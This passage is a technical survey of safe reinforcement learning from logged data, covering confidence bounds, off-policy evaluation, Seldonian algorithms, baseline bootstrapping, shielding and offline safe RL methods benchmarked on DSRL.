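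A filter also changes which states the system visits, so data recorded without the filter may represent those states poorly. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, trained a barrier for a robot arm on labelled safe and unsafe states and on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles. The arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials with one fixed obstacle, but in only 33.0% with randomly placed ones. They attribute the drop to the difference between the training movements and the states the arm visited once the filter corrected its path.

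### Where the boundary lies

If the log for the robot on the track contained only the slow run to position 4, marked as safe, it would be identical whether the wall stood at 4.5 or at 50. A thousand more runs of the same kind would show more precisely how the robot moves, but not where the wall is.

A learner with such a log must find the boundary some other way. If it treats the edge of the data as the boundary, as the two demonstration methods do, the learned set may be safe but very small. Recorded violations and measured margins help, as they do in Bayesian optimisation, but a margin of one metre doesn't show whether the robot could still stop in time at a higher speed.

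Logs from the most careful operators contain the least information about how to recover near the edge of the safe set. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the logs contain no recoveries from its edge, so barrier methods have no recorded action there on which to base a certificate.

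## Certifying a new policy from logged data alone

A barrier function certifies a policy one state at a time, so it needs a recorded action near every state it covers. A team can instead check the policy as a whole by estimating its expected cost from the log and comparing the estimate with the budget. This requires no Lipschitz constant, norm bound or model of the dynamics. But the guarantee covers only the average cost per run, so a policy can pass and still be dangerous in a few states.

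### Testing the policy that produced the log

The behaviour policy itself is the easiest to check. Suppose that each run costs between 0 and 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.10, and the logged runs are independent and cost 0.08 on average. *Hoeffding's inequality* turns this average into an upper bound on the true expected cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_c \le \bar{C} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

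where $\bar{C}$ is the average of $n$ measurements that each lie between 0 and $b$. Here $b$ is 1, and 95% confidence means $\delta = 0.05$.

| Logged runs | Allowance for error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.119 | Fails |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.097 | Passes |

With this average, the policy needs at least 3,745 runs to pass. Failing with 1,000 means only that there are too few data to rule out that the policy is unsafe. The same calculation can supply the baseline cost that Liu and colleagues' online algorithm needs at the start.

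### Weighting the runs for a new policy

A new policy has no runs of its own. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates its cost from the runs of other policies, usually by *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have produced more often. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. The transition probabilities therefore cancel, and the weight of a run $\tau$ under the new policy $\pi$ is

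$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $w(\tau)\,C(\tau)$ over the log is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost, as long as the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ has a nonzero chance of taking any action that the new policy might take.

Suppose a robot makes one decision per run, and the behaviour policy turned left in 10% of runs. To evaluate a new policy that always turns left, we give those runs a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0. The weighted costs lie between 0 and 10, so $b$ is 10. Since the allowance for error is proportional to $b/\sqrt{n}$, we need 100 times as many runs, or 500,000, to get the same precision as before.

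This is wasteful, because 50,000 logs would already contain about 5,000 left turns. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted costs, even though most of them are 0. The *empirical Bernstein inequality* also uses their measured variance, and needs only about 29,000 logs for the same precision if each run's cost is either 0 or 1.

Long runs are a bigger problem because the ratios multiply across steps. If the new policy can be twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight can reach 1,024, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about five billion logs. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that such estimates tend to have too much variance to be informative for long-horizon problems.

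*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared several lower bounds on a policy's performance in the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to leave a valley. The comparison used 100,000 simulated runs of up to 20 steps, and performance was measured as a return between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

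| Method | 95% lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Capped returns | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless because performance can't be negative. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all runs to come from the same behaviour policy. The last method, which the researchers developed, caps each weighted return at a threshold, here about 100, then applies a variance-based inequality. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true performance. The method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound.

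Capping the weights lowers the estimated cost, which makes a policy look safer than it is. Actions missing from the log have the same effect. Suppose that in 30% of its runs the new policy takes an action that never appears in the log, and that this action always causes a cost of 1. If its other runs have an average cost of 0.08, its true expected cost is 0.356, but the weighted costs average only 0.056 in expectation because the log contains none of the harmful runs.

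A team can avoid this by treating $1 - C$ as the return and calculating a lower bound on it. The missing runs then count as returns of 0, the worst case, and the estimated cost is 0.356. This requires more data. In the left-turn example, a team using the empirical Bernstein inequality would need about 216,000 logs instead of 29,000.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

So far the new policy has been fixed in advance. A team that uses the same log to choose a policy and to test its safety will tend to find one that looks safe by luck. If twenty unsafe candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

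Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by splitting the log:

1. They put a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. They use the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
3. They calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
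4. If the bound reaches the user's threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The probability of returning a policy below the threshold is at most $\delta$. An algorithm could meet this bound by never returning a policy, so it also matters how much data the method needs to find an improvement. In mountain car, the version with capped returns needed 900 runs.

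With little training data, the search often picks a candidate that looks excellent and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only mixtures of the initial policy and another policy. In an equal mixture, for example, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the mixing proportion by cross-validation, which reduced the data needed in mountain car from 900 runs to 400.

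Student's t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds but rely on approximations. The t-test treats the average return as normally distributed, while the bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Algorithms that use these methods are called "semi-safe". In experiments that alternated between collecting data and improving the policy, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 runs. Across a grid world, mountain car and a digital marketing simulation, unsafe policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases, well below the 5% allowed. But most of these tests were for lower bounds on returns, and an upper bound on weighted costs can fail more often than intended if the sample misses rare, very large values.

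The 5% limit applies to a single test, so a team's total risk increases if it tests another candidate after a failure. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's limit for $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$, so ten rounds at 5% each could carry a total risk of up to 50%. A team can plan for several candidates by dividing the 5% between them. Under Hoeffding's inequality, testing ten at 0.5% each would require only about 77% more data than testing one at 5%. *SNPL* (2025) tests several candidates together with corrected bounds and returns the baseline if none passes, but its safety guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

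### Seldonian algorithms

In the 2015 method, "safe" means that the new policy performs well enough on its main objective. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to constraints that differ from the objective. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

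$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy or other solution that the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive when the solution behaves undesirably. A cost budget $d$ gives $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - d$. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$, and the algorithm's designer must ensure that the guarantee holds. Returning "no solution found" always counts as acceptable.

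The researchers tested the idea on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The policy decided how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial policy. A standard algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

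Zero failures in 200 independent trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The algorithm was also only *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning it relied on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that the average is normally distributed.

An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), also classes Berkenkamp and colleagues' controller tuning as quasi-Seldonian. But their algorithm chooses which experiments to run and relies on a Gaussian process, whereas the insulin algorithm needs only recorded runs and known action probabilities.

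*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same split between choosing and testing to certify that a new policy beats a baseline, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy that a third party has already trained. A team could still run the safety test on such a policy, but a failed test wouldn't show how to make the policy safe.

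### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Importance weighting works poorly on long runs because it treats each run as one measurement. If the system has finitely many states, a team can instead count how often each action appears in each state and build a model from the counts. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses such a model to improve a known baseline policy, usually the one that produced the data. Its method, SPIBB, copies the baseline's probability for every state-action pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ recorded visits and optimises the remaining probabilities.

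Suppose the threshold is 10 visits, and the log contains the following data for one state:

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline probability | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | 35 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Right | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

SPIBB moves the combined probability of the two well-sampled actions to the better one and leaves the rare action at 0.05. The relaxed variant can lower a rare action's probability but not raise it. If five lucky visits had given "right" an estimated value of 9, an ordinary algorithm would always choose it, while both versions of SPIBB would leave it at 0.05.

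The threshold comes from an earlier result about learning from a complete data set. Let $V$ be an upper limit on the size of the total discounted reward. If every state-action pair has at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}\right)$$

recorded visits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the best policy in the estimated model is within $\zeta$ of the true optimum. $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid with 25 cells and four actions, with $V = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 8.2 million visits for each of the 100 pairs.

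SPIBB treats $N_\wedge$ as a setting instead of a requirement on the data. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected reward satisfies $J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_b) - \zeta$, where $\pi_b$ is the baseline and

$$\zeta = \frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\!\left(\frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}\right)} - \big(\hat{J}_r(\pi) - \hat{J}_r(\pi_b)\big).$$

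The first term allows for errors in the model, and the bracket is the improvement the model predicts. For a fixed $V$, the first term grows linearly with the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. By contrast, Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data needed by importance-weighting methods grows exponentially with the horizon.

At practical thresholds, though, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments. For the small grid, this makes the first term about 181, although the largest possible loss is 2. The evidence for SPIBB is therefore mainly experimental. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests on 100,000 randomly generated data sets, and SPIBB did better than existing methods on average and in the worst runs. The relaxed variant was usually even safer, although the theorem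 doesn't cover it.

As in *Hi-CoLA*, "safe" in this theorem means that the new policy's expected reward is not much worse than the baseline's, not that the policy meets a cost constraint. Even if the baseline meets the constraint, the new policy may earn more reward by causing more harm, unless the reward accounts for that harm. If the rare action in the table could destroy the robot, SPIBB would keep taking it 5% of the time.

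### Adding a shield

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this problem with a *shield*, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the algorithm optimises the policy. Shields usually require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, but this method builds the shield from the log, given a list of unsafe states to avoid and target states to reach.

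First, it estimates the probability of each possible transition and puts an interval around the estimate. If the log contains $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the interval extends on either side by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the total failure probability $\delta_I$ divided by the number of possible transitions. All the intervals together contain the true probabilities with probability at least $1-\delta_I$.

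Next, the method calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, using the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Let $Q(s,a)$ be this chance if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then always acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action only if $Q(s,a) > 1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is the tolerated risk. The method removes the other actions from the baseline, shares their probability among the allowed ones, and runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

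The shield guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta_I$, that every allowed action leaves a way to reach the target with a risk of at most $\theta$. It does not guarantee that the policy will follow that way. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.2, and in each of five successive states the agent can choose between a completely safe action and one with a 15% chance of immediate failure. The shield could allow all five risky actions, because a safe continuation exists after each one. A policy that took them all would avoid failure only 44% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk, which makes it easier to compute.

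The theorem also assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, and that every state has at least one action that passes the test. The second assumption is hard to meet with little data. One benchmark has 50 states, four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action, or about 800 transitions. With $\delta_I = 0.1$, an interval extends 0.70 on either side after ten visits and still 0.22 after a hundred. If no action passes, the method allows the one closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, but the theorem doesn't cover those states.

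The researchers compared shielded and unshielded methods on four simulated benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They set the SPIBB threshold between 3 and 7 visits. With small data sets, the shielded versions did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The difference was largest in a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs outperformed the unshielded average at every data set size. On a slippery grid with holes, the shielded policies trained on little data usually avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods performed similarly.

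Part of this advantage comes from the list of unsafe states and the map of possible transitions, which the unshielded methods did not receive. Galesloot and colleagues also infer safety from reward, which is negative for entering an unsafe state and zero or positive otherwise. A negative average therefore shows that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too. In the benchmark with 800 transitions, even the shielded policies had slightly negative averages when data were scarce.

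### What the log has to contain

All these methods need the behaviour policy, or a good estimate of it. Importance weighting divides by the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so an error in them can multiply at every step. If the true probability of each recorded action is 0.1 and the team's estimate is 0.2, the weight of a ten-step run is too small by a factor of 1,024. Galesloot and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy by counting how often it took each action in each state. This is harder for the drone team, whose members adjusted the gains by hand, perhaps in response to wind that nobody recorded.

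The new policy's actions must also overlap with those in the log. If one controller flew the drone all year and always took the same action in a given state, importance weighting can't evaluate a controller that acts differently, however many flights were logged. SPIBB would copy the old controller wherever the new one might differ. Theories of coverage describe more precisely how much overlap offline learning needs.

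Certification assumes that the environment stays the same after the data is logged. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it changes, and mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason.

Finally, the logged data must include a record of the harm. Thomas and colleagues say that the Seldonian framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. For example, a safety test on held-out flights would have missed the danger in Berkenkamp and colleagues' second drone experiment if the log had contained only position errors.

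### Collecting the missing data safely

If the log has too few relevant runs, the team has to collect more, but running the new policy to evaluate it may be unsafe. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies how to collect the most informative data while staying close to the performance of a known safe default policy. It measures safety by a constraint value, for which higher is better. After every episode $k$, the total expected constraint value so far must be at least $(1-\alpha)\,k\,V_0$, where $V_0$ is the default policy's constraint value and $\alpha$ is the tolerated fractional loss.

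For example, suppose the default policy has a value of 10 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Nine episodes with the default policy earn 90, which is just enough to allow a tenth episode with a value of 0. The algorithm tracks this allowance as a safety budget, using pessimistic estimates of the values of its past policies. It runs the default policy whenever the budget is negative.

When the budget allows, the algorithm favours actions that the new policy takes often and whose rewards are noisy. In a one-step problem where the new policy takes two actions equally often and their rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the ideal data set contains three trials of the noisier action for every trial of the other. Running the new policy would collect equal numbers of each.

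Mukherjee and colleagues compare the squared error of their estimate with that of an ideal safe method that knows the reward variances in advance. The excess error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/2}$ for $n$ samples, compared with $n^{-1}$ for running the new policy itself in a bandit problem. With 100 times as much data, the excess is 1,000 times smaller instead of 100 times. The $n^{-3/2}$ rate holds only for some problems, because in others even the ideal method can't collect data efficiently without breaking the constraint.

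Like net violation, the budget lets good episodes offset bad ones. This may be acceptable in web marketing, one of the paper's examples, but not for drone flights. The method also assumes known transition probabilities, which the drone team would have to get from an accurate simulator or further flights.

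## Offline safe reinforcement learning and its test results

Offline safe reinforcement learning uses the log to produce a candidate policy, which a certified test can then reject if it is dangerous. The methods usually use neural networks and don't provide a certificate for the resulting policy. Researchers evaluate them by running the finished policies in a simulator, which a team with only a log can't do.

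### Why unrecorded actions look cheap

Most methods learn a *value function* $Q_r(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a similar function $Q_c(s,a)$ for cost. In standard Q-learning, each recorded step moves the reward estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The log contains $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum also covers actions that nobody tried in $s'$. The network produces a number for those actions too, and no data can correct it.

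Choosing the action with the best estimate tends to select the largest errors. Suppose ten unrecorded actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten estimates would then be about 0.19 on average. A learner with a cost limit of 0.2 would often accept that action, and the error would carry over into the estimates for earlier states. An offline learner can't discover the error by trying the action.

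The remedy is pessimism, which for reward means estimating low and for cost means estimating high. Suppose the learner has a lower bound $\underline{J}_r$ on every policy's reward and an upper bound $\overline{J}_c$ on its cost. It picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\underline{J}_r$ among those with $\overline{J}_c \le d$. If the bounds are valid, then

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le \overline{J}_c(\hat\pi) \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_r(\hat\pi) \ge \underline{J}_r(\hat\pi) \ge \underline{J}_r(\pi)$$

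for every policy $\pi$ that passes the same cost test. The data therefore need to describe only one good policy accurately, because the learner will do about as well as that policy or better. Caution about reward alone isn't enough, since an action with an accurate reward estimate may still have a badly underestimated cost.

Neural networks don't supply valid bounds, so practical methods approximate pessimism in other ways.

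### Penalties, visit weights, cost targets and feasible states

Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), which Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced in 2022, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. CPQ trains a generative network on the recorded actions and penalises actions that don't resemble them. It updates its reward estimates using only safe transitions. Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *LexiSafe* (2026) that the penalty can distort the value estimates and make the policy generalise poorly.

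COptiDICE, from Lee, Paduraru and colleagues in the same year, estimates how often a new policy would visit each recorded state-action pair. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on a pair, and $\rho_\beta(s,a)$ the share in the log. The method learns the ratio $w$ of the two, which turns the new policy's cost into a weighted average over the log:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\beta(s,a)}, \qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\beta}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big].$$

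If 10% of the recorded steps are in a hazard zone and each of them has a cost of 1, the log's average cost is 0.1 per step. A policy that spends half as much time in the zone has a weight of 0.5 there and an average cost of 0.05. Unlike importance weights, these weights aren't multiplied across the steps of a run. But they have to be learned, and Yang and colleagues blame inaccurate weights for COptiDICE's poor test results.

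Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) in 2023. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate the recorded actions, and it uses no value functions. At each step, the network also receives the reward and cost still to come in that run. If a run has costs of 0, 1, 0 and 2, for example, the cost still to come is 3, 3, 2 and 2. At deployment, the user enters a target reward and a target cost, and the network imitates runs with similar totals. If no recorded run achieved the requested combination, such as a very high reward at a very low cost, nothing forces the network to keep to the cost target.

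FISOR, introduced by Zheng, Li and colleagues in 2024, has no cost budget and aims to prevent every violation. It first learns which states are *feasible*, meaning that some policy can keep the system safe from there on. The car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is in an infeasible state. Let $h(s)$ be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. As Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, such methods learn a function that satisfies

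$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

This is similar to the recursion for a learned barrier function, with the sign reversed. A state is feasible if some action has a $Q_h$ of zero or less. FISOR then trains a policy to choose rewarding actions within the feasible region.

### Shifted targets, adaptive penalties and ordered objectives

CDT has little to learn from if few recorded runs have a total cost close to the budget. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by changing the cost labels. Their method, B2R, discards every run that exceeds the budget $d$. It then adds the unused budget to the cost still to come at every step of the remaining runs:

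$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + \big(d - C(\tau)\big),$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the run's total cost. With a budget of 10, a run with a total cost of 4 now starts with 10 still to spend and ends with 6 left over. The network therefore learns to associate the target of 10 with every safe run, not just with the few that used the whole budget. When the researchers left out this shift, costs rose on nearly all of nine test tasks, often above the limit.

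Su and colleagues also give a safety theorem, but its assumptions contain most of its conclusion. They assume that the policy's implicit prediction of each step's cost is within $\sigma$ of the true cost on average, and that the predictions over $H$ steps add up to at most $d - \delta/2$. The expected cost is therefore at most $d - \delta/2 + \sigma H$. The theorem states a tighter bound, $d - \delta + \sigma H$, which can't be right. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 4$ and $\sigma H = 1$, a policy with a correctly predicted cost of 8 meets the assumptions but exceeds the stated bound of 7.

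Another common approach adjusts a price $\lambda$ on cost, as OptPess-PrimalDual does online. Offline, the learner can't measure the current policy's cost, so errors in its estimate also affect the price. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the continuous price with a few fixed options, such as 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. Their algorithm, O3SRL, repeats these steps:

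1. It draws a price at random from the current probabilities.
2. It trains the policy briefly, usually for ten updates, on the combined reward $r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)d)$.
3. It makes the price more likely if the policy's estimated value under that price is low.

When a policy exceeds the cost budget, high penalty weights give it a low value, so the algorithm chooses high weights more often. It therefore does not need to evaluate cost separately in every round, although it still relies on a learned value.

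Yang and colleagues' method, LexiSafe, gives safety priority over reward. Each training step first adjusts the policy to reduce cost, then adjusts it again to increase reward, with a penalty on cost to preserve the earlier reduction. Both adjustments use only recorded actions. A second version handles several costs in order of importance. In a driving simulator, it reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then increased the reward. A simpler method that combined the costs and reward into one weighted sum didn't produce a satisfactory policy at any crash weight tested, up to 5,000 times the weight on speeding.

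The penalty in the single-cost version depends on an estimate of the policy's cost, which Yang and colleagues propose to calculate from a random sample of the log. Such a sample measures the behaviour policy's cost, not the new policy's, although they call the estimate unbiased. If the behaviour policy was over budget, the penalty will keep rising even when the new policy is within budget.

### Coverage and what the theorems promise

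Theorems about offline learning need a formal definition of coverage. A common one says that the log covers a policy $\pi$ with coefficient $M$ if

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) \le M\,\rho_\beta(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

In a one-step problem where the behaviour policy turned left 10% of the time, the coefficient $M$ is 10 for a policy that always turns left. If the behaviour policy never turned left, no finite $M$ exists. In longer tasks, $M$ can stay small even when importance weights for whole runs are huge, because the route by which the behaviour policy reached a state doesn't matter. But if a state can only be reached through a long sequence of actions that the behaviour policy rarely took, $M$ is huge too.

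*Full coverage* means that one $M$ holds for every policy the learner might consider. This is a demanding assumption for safety because the log must also contain the dangerous behaviour. *Partial coverage* only requires the log to cover a good policy to compare the result with.

Yang and colleagues assume coverage of every policy they consider. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy from the cost-reduction phase satisfies

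$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}}) \le d + O\!\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{M\,\big(nL\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and the network has $n$ parameters in $L$ layers. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, a maximum cost of 1, perfect coverage ($M = 1$), a million recorded steps, and a three-layer network with 20,000 parameters, the error term is about 31,000, ignoring constants. The discounted cost, however, can never exceed 200. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose and that $M$ is difficult to estimate.

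The proof also treats a small average error over the logged data as a small error everywhere, which the coverage assumption doesn't justify. The theorem covers only $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, not the policy that a user would deploy, which is also trained to maximise reward. The paper bounds this final policy's loss of reward but not its cost.

Partial coverage is enough for a bound that follows from Chemingui and colleagues' analysis. Their theorem concerns an idealised O3SRL that averages its policies over all rounds. It shows that neither changing the policy nor changing the price can improve the outcome by more than

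$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The first term is the average error of the offline learning algorithm. It depends on how well the log covers the best policy for the combined reward, and with good coverage it typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The second term is the average regret in choosing the penalty weights over $T$ rounds, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within budget, $\lambda^*$ the ideal price and $\lambda_{\max}$ the highest price available. Standard duality arguments then give, for the averaged policy $\bar\pi$,

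$$J_r(\bar\pi) \ge J_r(\pi^*) - 2\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_c(\bar\pi) \le d + \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda^*} \quad\text{if } \lambda_{\max} > \lambda^*.$$

The policy therefore satisfies the constraint on expected cost only approximately. For example, if the budget is 10, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the largest allowed Lagrange multiplier exceeds the optimal one by 2, the expected cost may be as high as 10.5. Individual runs may have far higher costs, because the bound applies only to the average. If the range of allowed multipliers is too narrow, there is no bound on the violation.

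The algorithm in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem. It trains for only ten updates per round and returns the last policy instead of the average, so the evidence for its safety comes only from the experiments.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most of that evidence comes from DSRL, a collection of data sets and 38 simulated tasks from three simulators. In Safety Gymnasium, robots have to reach goals, push objects or run within a speed limit. In Bullet Safety Gym, they run between boundaries or in circles. The third, MetaDrive, simulates driving. The recorded runs vary in how often they break the constraint.

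The benchmark rescales reward and cost so that results are comparable across tasks:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{d}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are constants for each task, and a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The normalised cost depends on both the policy's behaviour and the budget. In the DroneCircle task, a policy trained with no penalty for cost had a normalised cost of 18.18 with a budget of 5 and 2.27 with a budget of 40, though its actual cost was about 91 per episode in both cases.

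The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit. Su and colleagues averaged their results over three limits, and Chemingui and colleagues used a strict limit of 5. BC-Safe imitates the recorded runs that stayed within the limit.

| Method | Over the limit, all 38 tasks (Su and colleagues) | Over the limit, 8 Bullet tasks (Su and colleagues) | Over the limit, same 8 tasks, budget of 5 (Chemingui and colleagues) |
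|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| CPQ | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| CDT | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| FISOR | Not tested | Not tested | 2 |
| B2R | 3 | 1 | Not tested |
| O3SRL | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |

Simple imitation of safe runs was safer than three more complicated methods in the 38-task comparison, but its average reward was lower than CDT's in all three simulators. With a budget of 5, it also exceeded the limit on seven of eight tasks, probably because few recorded runs are that safe and small imitation errors quickly use up a small budget.

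A policy can keep its cost low without doing anything useful. CPQ stayed far below the cost limit on all nine driving tasks, but its average normalised reward was −0.06, which suggests that the car hardly drove. On the same tasks, B2R had an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 62% of the limit. B2R's three failures were all on tasks that involve moving in a circle. Su and colleagues attribute them to the data, where high rewards come with high costs and there are too few examples of precise control near the boundary.

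Averages can also hide unsafe policies. B2R's 35 successes are based on results averaged over three budgets, so a task can count as safe even if the policy exceeded the strictest budget. O3SRL's result on DroneRun is an average over three trained policies, with a mean normalised cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if two policies had almost no cost and the third had a cost of about twice the budget. A team that trained only one policy could have got the unsafe one.

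Good results on one set of tasks may not carry over to others. Chemingui and colleagues also ran seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 10. O3SRL exceeded the budget on one task. FISOR, which is designed to avoid every violation, exceeded it on three. Its costs were 15 and 18 times the budget on two circle tasks.

Yang and colleagues report that LexiSafe stayed within budget on all twelve tasks they tested. So did FISOR and LSPC-O, an earlier method that uses separate models for safety and performance. LexiSafe earned more reward because it used more of the budget. On seven Bullet tasks, its average reward was 0.61 with half the budget, compared with 0.54 with 23% for LSPC-O and 0.40 with 1% for FISOR. A team that cares mainly about avoiding harm might prefer either of the older methods.

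A larger budget should allow more reward, and O3SRL's results on DroneCircle show this trade-off:

| Budget | Reward | Normalised cost | Actual cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | About 1 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.36 | About 7 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.85 | About 34 |

Raising the cost budget from 5 to 40 increased the reward by a third and multiplied the actual cost by about 30.

### Choosing settings without a trial run

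Every method has settings that affect safety, such as the size of a penalty. Researchers can run a policy in a benchmark's simulator, see that it is unsafe and change the settings. A team with only logged data can't do this, so its results may be worse than the benchmark results.

Chemingui and colleagues object to methods with a fixed penalty. On DroneCircle with a budget of 5, they trained a policy at each of five fixed penalties. The normalised costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0, while the rewards fell from 0.90 to 0.39. The team could not have used the log to find where between the third and fourth penalties the policy becomes safe.

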